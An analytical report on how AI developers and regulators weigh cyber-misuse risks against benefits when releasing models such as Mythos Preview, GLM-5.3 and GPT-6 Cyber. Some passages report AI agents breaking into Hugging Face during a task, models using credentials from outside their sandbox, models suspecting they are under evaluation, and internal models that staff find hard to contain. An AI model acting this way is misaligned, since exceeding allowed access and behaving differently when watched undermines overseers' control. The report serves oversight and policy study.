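The data end in August, so they cover the period before GLM-5.3's release and only the first days after it. The rise began before the release, so a higher number in autumn would not by itself show that the release had any effect. The data do provide a baseline for later comparisons. With an average of 11 zero-days a month, chance alone would produce 18 or more in about one month in thirty. Over three months, when 33 would be expected, a total of 44 or more would be about as unlikely. If the release raised the rate by 10%, the increase would take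 years to detect in such data.

Later discoveries will also change the counts. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes this in its review of zero-days in 2025 and warns that the review may not cover every attack.

Damage matters most for M, but nobody has measured it across the economy. Counts of exploited flaws don't include how many victims each flaw had or what they lost. A total in dollars would also be hard to interpret, because a few huge thefts can dominate it. Lambert mentions a late-October incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, where hackers were suspected of stealing billions. He notes that such exchanges have a long history of hacks, so even a theft that large may have little to do with new AI models.

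Better measures would include insurance claims, ransom payments and days of lost service at hospitals and companies. These figures usually arrive months late, but evaluators could use them to tell whether the extra attacks harmed more people or mostly failed.

### What companies see of misuse

AI companies publish reports on accounts they have blocked and attacks they have detected. The strongest example of 2026 came in May, three months before GLM-5.3. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day attack tool that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The tool would have let criminals bypass the second login step on a popular open-source system, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the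 flaw first.

A case like this proves that a kind of misuse occurs, which the PPOu framework would count as observed use. It doesn't show how common the misuse is. A company's count of blocked accounts rises when more people misuse its models, but also when the company hires more investigators.

An even greater problem is that each company sees only its own users. Suppose 100 attackers use a closed model and the company catches 30 of them. An open-weight model then appears, 60 of the 100 switch to it, and 50 new attackers start using it. If the company still catches 30% of the 40 attackers who remain, its next report will show a fall from 30 cases to 12, although the total number of attackers has grown from 100 to 150.

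In the print-server campaign, the attacker used OpenAI's Codex software with a DeepSeek model. If all the requests went to that model, OpenAI would have had nothing to detect or block. Companies that investigate break-ins see attacks regardless of which model the attackers used, so their reports are more useful for studying an open release, although they often cannot tell which model it was.

Blocking a request doesn't necessarily prevent an attack, since the attacker may switch to a substitute. Companies could learn more by agreeing on common definitions and publishing how many accounts they examined as well as how many they blocked. Investigators could also record which model an attacker used, whenever the evidence allows.

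### What the autumn settled

Lambert reconsidered his argument on October 30, after what people had begun to call "Black October". He still largely stands by it but regrets not defining "fine". He now expects an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software, and concedes that "fine" understates this for anyone who hadn't expected turbulence. He also thinks he should have given more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability in measured terms.

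Lambert says some critics replied that leading AI researchers had never predicted a true disaster. He answered with the April quotations and argued that what matters is how the public and the government understood the warnings. That is a fair complaint about communication, but it doesn't make a vague warning testable. Of the three statements he quotes, only Wiblin's clearly predicts a disaster, and it was about Mythos Preview in April, not a slightly weaker model in August.

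The events are evidence against the most extreme prediction, that open access to this level of capability would quickly cripple computer systems everywhere. By the end of October, the trouble had mainly affected people who run large digital services, and public infrastructure had kept working. The events are much weaker evidence against a prediction of rare disasters. If the release had created a 20% yearly chance of a disaster, the chance of ten weeks without one would still have been 96%.

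The warnings about speed have proved more accurate. In November, Google and Mandiant reported an AI system that attacks already patched flaws without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). This report and the print-server campaign confirm that attackers now do what researchers had measured in the laboratory. Estimates that assume attackers need weeks to exploit a flaw after its fix is published are out of date.

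It is still unclear how much of this GLM-5.3 caused. Nobody has tied any of the main cases to it, and the rise in exploitation began months before its release. But attackers could have used it in cases that nobody has discovered or traced to a model. Google could reduce the uncertainty by repeating its analysis for September to December, and again six months later, after more of the hidden attacks have come to light. Even a clear rise would probably reflect the combined effect of all the models released in 2026, not just GLM-5.3.

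## What company frameworks and laws ask developers to weigh

AI companies mostly use safety frameworks they write themselves to decide whether to release a model. They test their models for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards if they find any. Laws in the European Union, California and New York now cover some of the same issues. The frameworks and laws deal mainly with harm, and neither sets a method for measuring benefits.

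### Four company frameworks

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the February 2025 version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its 2025 framework was still the basis of its approach to severe risks.

| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Google (version 3.1, April 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Meta (February 2025) |
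|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers stricter treatment? | Evidence that a model can, for example, "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use catastrophic chemical or biological weapons | Tests and expert judgment that a model has reached a set level of capability, for example in cyberattacks | Evidence of "high" or "critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A model would help significantly with a catastrophic attack, or make one possible |
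| Must the company compare with existing tools or rivals? | With the AI of 2023 for novel weapons; with rivals only if it uses them to justify its own risk | No, but it may take rivals' models into account | With the tools of 2021 for biology; rivals are optional | With existing tools that don't use AI |
| Do benefits count? | It must explain whether risks are "justified by corresponding benefits"; no method | They can justify releasing weights openly; no method | They are a reason to build models, but there is no test | It considers both benefits and risks; no method |
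| Who decides? | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Senior managers |

OpenAI's biology threshold comes closest to what an uplift trial measures. A model reaches the "high" level if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with the tools available in 2021. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a capability only if its possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible.

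Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. It says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, which it assesses under a separate compliance framework. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz calls the omission odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough.

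The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline and Anthropic a fixed 2023 one, while Google can use the current baseline. Google reasons that if other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It also considers how often related events have happened and how severe they were, so base rates can affect its decision.

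Of the four frameworks, only Google's has a benefit test for a particular kind of release, the open release of model weights. A model that reaches a misuse threshold normally needs strong protection against theft of its weights. Google can waive this requirement if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". The waiver makes sense because weights that anyone can download don't need protection from theft. The remaining risk of harm must still be acceptable. Google doesn't define what counts as a benefit.

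Anthropic weighs benefits against risks in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to analyze that model's risks but not its benefits. In its first report, from February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The benefits it listed included discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, safety methods that other companies could copy, and advice to policymakers.

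These are mostly benefits of having Anthropic among the leading AI companies, not of releasing a particular model. Anthropic considered what it adds beyond the rest of the industry, a kind of counterfactual, but didn't estimate the size of the benefits. It judged the risks low and expected to give the benefits more weight in its reasoning if risks rose. The August report reached the same conclusion. Mowshowitz commented, "They would think that," and added that the company obviously can't be objective about itself.

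*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's latest version, criticizes it for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. The objection applies to all four companies, since each judges its own releases. Anthropic has to get an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits important information, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. The trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, had not requested a review of the August report.

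### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards, delay a release or stop development. Google works out how a model could cause severe harm and sets the threshold at the minimum ability this would require. It then tests models against a lower alert level. A model that reaches this level might cross the threshold before the next full assessment. For example, if the threshold corresponds to 80 points on a test and models gain up to 10 points between assessments, the alert level would be 70. When a model reaches the alert level, Google examines it more closely and usually adds safeguards. If the model turns out to be far from the threshold, Google may raise the alert level instead.

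Sometimes testers can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out critical capability in its upcoming model Astra. If a developer treats a model with such a result as having crossed the threshold, the burden of proof is on those who think the model is safe.

A threshold depends on what a model can do. A net-benefit test also depends on who already has that capability, how well potential victims can defend themselves and what legitimate users gain. Two equally capable models can therefore deserve different treatment. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to put the same filter on two such models, and attackers can get a good open-weight substitute for only one of them. With invented yearly figures:

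| Substitute for attackers | Harm the filter prevents | Cost to legitimate users | Value of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80m | $30m | +$50m |
| Open-weight model | $10m | $20m | −$10m |

Legitimate users lose less in the second row because some of those the filter blocks can also switch to the open model. A threshold would require the filter in both cases. It can also be too lenient, letting through a less capable model that makes fraud cheaper against people with no good defense.

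Thresholds still have practical advantages. A company can set one before it knows whether the result will be inconvenient, and it can test a model in days or weeks, long before most data on benefits and misuse exist. Outsiders can also check some of its promises. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. Outsiders would find it much harder to prove that a company had broken a rule requiring benefits to exceed harms, since the company could always defend a slightly higher estimate of the benefits.

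But companies can change their thresholds and deadlines. After missing the deadline, Anthropic extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. In 2026 it revised its thresholds for novel biological weapons and for automated AI research. Mowshowitz accepts that companies sometimes have good reasons to loosen a rule, but he wants them to honor thresholds even when crossing one seems harmless, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to disregard them.

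Some thresholds are also hard to check. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Even when a model has clearly crossed a threshold, it may be unclear what the company has to do. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI doesn't say how confident it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment.

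Developers can combine the two approaches. They can use a threshold to identify the few models that need a full net-benefit estimate, then use that estimate to help choose among release options.

### When a rival releases a similar model

OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements in a field if another developer releases a model that has high or critical capability in that field but lacks comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report, described the clause as a sign of competitive pressure to release models quickly.

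The argument for the clause is based on marginal risk. If attackers can download an equally capable model, strict filters on a closed one stop few attacks but still hinder legitimate users. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 had made this a realistic possibility by autumn 2026.

The main objection is that the least careful developer can set the standard for everyone. Suppose three companies have safeguards rated 8 out of 10 when a fourth releases a comparable model with safeguards rated 2. Each of the three could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the fourth. Each could also argue that its change adds little to the overall risk, although together they would have given up most of their protection. OpenAI's condition about overall risk prevents this only if the company considers how others will respond.

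It is also hard to judge whether two models are comparable. A company that wanted to relax its safeguards could choose whichever comparison suited it, for instance by citing Kimi K3's scores on standard benchmarks and ignoring its weakness at building attacks.

Anthropic's policy makes it harder for the company to justify its models by pointing to competitors. If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high but defends its own models partly on the grounds that they add little to it, it has to describe the competition, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the total.

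Anthropic has also made commitments for cases where its rivals are careful or far behind, but the strongest of these apply only to models that could automate AI research. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay its own until it can match those measures. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

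These commitments replaced a simpler one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, it no longer promises to pause regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Critics of OpenAI's clause fear much the same outcome, but they conclude that careful companies should keep their safeguards whatever their rivals do.

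### What governments require

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), comes closest of the public documents to a net-benefit test. NTIA assessed the marginal risks and benefits of open-weight models compared with closed models and other existing technology. The benefits included wider access to research, more competition and the ability to use a model without sending data to its developer. NTIA described the risks and benefits in words and did not combine them into a total.

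NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government leave them unrestricted for now, collect evidence on risks and benefits, and be ready to act if the evidence changed, possibly by restricting access. This approach avoids a burdensome rule based on guesses, but a government can't recall models that developers publish while it is collecting evidence. The recommendations were not binding, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the report.

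The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies can show that they comply by signing and following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories use measurable tiers to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. They then evaluate the model, allow a safety margin and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. They must examine risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, but they don't have to estimate the model's benefits.

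California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

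The California law includes a limited form of marginal risk. Developers can leave out the risk from information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if the source is not another AI model of this kind. They can therefore leave out the risk from information found in a textbook, but not from information available only through a rival's chatbot. This keeps each new chatbot from loosening the standard for the next.

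New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in 2027 and largely follows California's approach. The stricter version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned any release that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Courts often consider an activity's benefits when deciding whether its risk is unreasonable, so this wording might have made benefits relevant indirectly. The governor and legislators dropped the ban in their final agreement.

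NIST's draft federal guideline on misuse is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws but did not require developers to assess risks or benefits.

None of these laws requires developers to estimate benefits. One likely reason is that, as GovAI notes, company frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in the EU, California and New York. There is also a reasonable argument for leaving benefits out. Developers already have a strong incentive to count the benefits that customers pay for, but much of the harm from misuse falls on other people. Regulators can therefore concentrate on the harm. Companies could also use a legal test of benefits to excuse risky releases.

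This argument is weaker for benefits that bring in no revenue, such as repairs to free software. Under these laws, a developer can withhold a model from volunteer maintainers and small hospitals without finding out what they lose.

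## Which methods were used in actual release decisions

OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 was an early case of a developer holding back a model because of possible misuse. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only a small version. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one in November. In the meantime, researchers surveyed how believable people found the text, tested whether extremists could adapt the model, and built software to detect its output. OpenAI's *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) reported that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, that a detector recognized about 95% of it, and that there was no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then, two researchers from Brown University had also published a model of the same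 size. OpenAI therefore had evidence about the model's capability, its observed use and the available substitutes, but did not estimate what legitimate users lost by waiting nine months.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of partners instead of selling it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never published a system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, without offering the model commercially. In the card, Anthropic explains that it restricted the model because the abilities that help defenders could also speed up attacks if everyone had them, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction.

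Benchmark scores alone would hardly have justified this decision. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83% and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at each of 35 puzzles from Cybench. It solved every puzzle on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure how capable the model was.

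Tests closer to real attacks showed a much larger change. Opus 4.6 built working attacks from a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned this work into a standard test that left out the browser's other protections, and Mythos Preview succeeded reliably. An outside tester found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated company network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. UK AISI concluded from its own tests that the model could exploit systems with weak security.

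These tests measure what the model can do by itself. Anthropic's explanation of the decision contains no estimate of how many attackers would use the model or how much damage they would do.

The card also describes uplift trials, but these are in biology. In one, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult laboratory procedure with a virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people with Opus 4.6. A control group of 6 people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Anthropic had decided to consider the result notable if the average fell below 1.8.

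In a second trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a hypothetical catastrophe. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. More than a dozen experts also rated the model's help from 0 to 4, with a median of 2. Anthropic would have treated a rating of 4 from a third of them as a meaningful sign that the model could help create novel weapons, but no expert gave that rating.

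These results supported Anthropic's judgment that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic thought this risk would have stayed low even after a general release, so the biology trials were not the reason for the restriction.

Anthropic writes in the card that its policy is meant to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". The closest it comes to measuring a benefit is a survey in which technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of research, because research also needs computing power. Doubling the pace would require a productivity gain about ten times as large. Estimating B, the added benefit, requires the same step from time saved to final output, but Anthropic used the calculation to argue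 that the model had not reached a risk threshold for automated AI research.

Anthropic relied mostly on vetting partners instead of using filters. It monitored their use for signs of attacks but did not block requests automatically, so that defenders could work freely. Its argument for giving defenders a head start was qualitative and did not specify how long the head start should last. After four to five months, GLM-5.3 came close to matching the model's ability to build attacks.

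### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios reported that the company planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, and that it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* summarizes the published evidence, which was mostly benchmark scores. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly higher than Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build attacks, it scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's result but well below Mythos 5's 78.0%. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them increased more than the company intended.

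Two weeks is too short for most defenders to act on what they learn. Given the 43-day median for full patching and the exponential pattern in Commey's model, only about 20% of organizations would finish patching within two weeks, even if every fix were ready on the first day. The delay could also do little to make safeguards last, because users can remove them from open weights. Its main value was probably that partners could find and report some serious flaws before attackers had the model.

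Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders and wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". It offered to scan the code of open-source projects and published a count of flaws its models had found. It does not appear to have estimated how much harm this would prevent, and it acknowledged that it could not control how people used the weights.

Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 did poorly on ExploitBench. But GLM-5.3 did much better on that test, so Kimi K3's results are little evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do.

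Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. It removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.5 points). The removal also doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, which matters more to an attacker who needs many steps to succeed in a row.

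Removing training material makes more sense for an open-weight model than adding refusals, because it leaves no filter for users to switch off, though they can still train the model on their own material. Moonshot's two scores also allow a direct comparison of the same model with and without a protective measure, which is rare in these decisions. However, defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, and the hacking score doesn't measure how much defensive ability the model lost.

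Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so its remaining capability was high. The removal may have made attacks less reliable, but attackers could still get a substitute for a leading closed model.

### GPT-6 Cyber

On November 5 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding and confirming exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability "critical", the highest level in its Preparedness Framework.

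The safety test OpenAI built for the launch of GPT-6 Cyber measured the model's own behavior. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, explains that the test gives the model a difficult task and surrounds it with other services that are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of these services counts as a violation. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations.

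This test addresses a real source of harm. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on an assigned task, and in Yu and colleagues' trial, most of the testers with a model attacked forbidden targets. But staying within a user's limits doesn't prevent harm if the user is a criminal whose limits allow it. A result of zero also doesn't prove that the model is safe. In a September addition to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warned that the absence of observed failures in Astra, an earlier model, does not establish reliability in other settings.

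OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release of Astra, even though it was the company's first model to be rated "critical". In tests described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic security challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular later found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to Astra, but better at long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests.

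Two models with the same rating and similar abilities got very different releases, and the main difference was their safeguards. To justify releasing Astra, OpenAI cited the model's resistance to attempts to bypass its refusals, stricter refusals for users OpenAI considered high-risk, and monitoring. OpenAI trains its Cyber models to refuse less, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026). Customers must instead pass a check, and by default their requests must come from approved networks.

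OpenAI made a qualitative argument for giving defenders a head start. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says that defenders have little time left to prepare as attackers' capabilities spread, and proposes getting advanced models to trusted defenders before attackers use AI on a large scale. OpenAI did not forecast when attackers would reach that scale or calculate how long the head start should be.

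OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 argued more specifically that broad access would benefit security because the model seemed better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. This is a simple offense-defense comparison based on tests. But a model that is better at writing fixes could still cause more harm than it prevents, because fixes take weeks to reach users. OpenAI also warned that the defensive advantage might shrink as models improved, and GPT-6 Cyber later proved far better at building attacks.

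### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations. The two differ only in safeguards and access, as did the June versions, which Anthropic called two configurations of one model.

Fable and Mythos use the same model, so a capability test can't explain why only Fable is public. The decision depends on how well Fable's safeguards stop attackers and how well Anthropic's checks on Mythos applicants identify attackers. If either fails, an attacker gets much the same capability as an approved Mythos user.

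Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior by Mythos 5.2 as low. In tests using a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model, Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But it was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

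These results, like OpenAI's test with the vulnerable services, concern what a model does against its users' wishes. They don't show how many criminals will get past Fable's filters or how much legitimate work the filters will block. Anthropic's Risk Reports don't provide these missing estimates, because they don't quantify the benefits.

### The methods set against the decisions

A dash means that the method had no known role in the decision.

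| Method | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Cyber | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Main reason for restriction | Main reason for delay | Scores with and without attack material | "Critical" rating | Same model in both forms |
| Safeguards | Vetting and monitoring | Two weeks of testing | Removal of training material | Vetting and approved networks | Filters for Fable, vetting for Mythos |
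| Tests of the model's own behavior | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Uplift trials | For biology thresholds | – | – | – | – |
| Defender head start | Argued in words | Early access for partners | – | Argued in words | – |
| Attack base rates | – | – | – | – | – |
| Benefits | Described, no total | Described, no total | – | Described, no total | – |
| Net estimate | – | – | – | – | – |

Capability tests mostly determined which models got special treatment, and safeguards and vetting determined who could use them. Developers did not always base their judgments about safeguards on published tests. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied more on choosing trustworthy partners than on showing that filters worked.

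Uplift trials played a small part in release decisions relative to the effort spent on them. Anthropic used them to judge whether its models had reached its biology thresholds, but it restricted Mythos Preview because of cybersecurity risks. Tests of the models' own behavior were more prominent, although they measure a different danger from misuse. Developers have to address both dangers, and a good result on one cannot offset a bad result on the other.

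The availability of substitutes influenced release decisions less than the public debate about it would suggest. Outside testers measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones, but no developer is known to have used those measurements to calculate the marginal risk of its release. Developers also did not publish any calculations that converted capability into expected harm. Anthropic says in the Mythos Preview card that how measured uplift translates into real-world biological risk depends on factors that are still hard to quantify.

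Companies may have made private estimates, and even a rough one could have influenced a decision. But outsiders can't check these estimates or tell whether a developer would have decided differently if the benefits had been half as large.

### Whether restricted access disarms defenders

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues that restricting models hinders defenders more than attackers. Attackers can use an open-weight model that refuses nothing, while defenders who rely on commercial services have to work around refusals or wait for approval.

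Good evidence shows that refusals hinder security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across leading models, so Hugging Face's experience was not unusual. These cases don't show that a general release without safeguards would be better, because it would also help low-skilled attackers, many of whom may lack the hardware to run a large open model.

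Developers have responded by adding levels of access. OpenAI's Daybreak Red program is for people who simulate attacks, and Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating incidents. Anthropic also loosens restrictions for verified professionals. This answers much of Saxe's objection for people who can get verified quickly, but not for defenders who are already under attack and have never applied.

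O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that a head start is useful but objects that it favors large companies. They can afford the contracts and compliance work that access requires, while the volunteers who maintain the software they depend on often can't. The volunteers may then receive a flood of reports from other people's AI tools without the same tools to deal with them.

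O'Shei does not say how many maintainers have applied or how many companies turned them away. Anthropic included open-source partners in Project Glasswing, and OpenAI is giving individual security researchers early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue. Z.ai has offered to scan open-source projects, which does not require maintainers to run a model. But many volunteers already have more reports than they can handle, so AI developers would help them more by supplying tested fixes and paying for maintenance than by giving them access.

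Developers could help show whether vetting excludes useful defenders by publishing how many companies and volunteers apply, how long each group waits, why each group's applications fail and how many serious flaws each group fixes. This information would not help attackers.

### Staff who think the strongest models are unsafe

Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on November 24 that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and staff have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

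Employees have information that outsiders lack, but they disagree. The report does not give a probability or size of harm that others could compare with the benefits. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Anthropic's reply matters for estimates of net benefit because they usually assume that an unreleased model does no harm. The break-in at Hugging Face came from agents in OpenAI's own test environments, so withholding a model from customers would not have prevented it. If a company keeps using a dangerous model for its own research, the no-release baseline should include the harm from that use. Besides withholding the model, the company may then need to limit internal use or stop training.

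### Commercial and political pressure

Commercial interests may also have influenced the decisions. A restricted model can attract well-paying customers, and warning that it is too dangerous for the public also advertises its abilities. Shao describes GPT-6 Cyber as part of OpenAI's effort to sell security tools to companies. It was OpenAI's fourth cyber model of the year, and the company had recently hired a chief revenue officer with a background in security software. The research firm Gartner expected worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure.

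A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI responded with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that nobody "should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, but OpenAI also began with a limited group of vetted companies and researchers. By May, its GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Such competition puts a company at a disadvantage if it holds a model back for long, whatever its estimate of the harm.

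Selling Fable to everyone and Mythos to vetted organizations lets Anthropic earn money from both groups, but a company that wanted to reduce misuse without denying everyone else the benefits would do the same. We can't tell from the decision alone which motive mattered more. Z.ai lost little by its two-week delay, which also brought attention to the model's scores, so the delay is weak evidence of caution.

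Three companies gave up something valuable, which suggests that concern about misuse had some effect on their decisions, though a shortage of computing power or fear of lawsuits could have had the same effect. Moonshot accepted a lower score on a test that rivals use to compare models, although its model remained strong and the announcement may have reassured customers. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, at least for a time. OpenAI delayed Astra in August after tests suggested critical hacking ability, and released it about four weeks later with stronger safeguards.

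Governments also influenced who got access. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens in June, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day later. The restriction left an open Chinese model as one of the best choices for some foreign users. Restricting one company's model can therefore move users to another with fewer safeguards.

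A company could make its motives easier to judge by stating, before the final tests, which results would lead it to delay or restrict a model and how much it expects to earn from each option. If it then restricted a model that would have been very profitable, outsiders would have good evidence that safety had affected the decision. If it loosened its standards whenever a rival released something similar, competition would be the more likely explanation.
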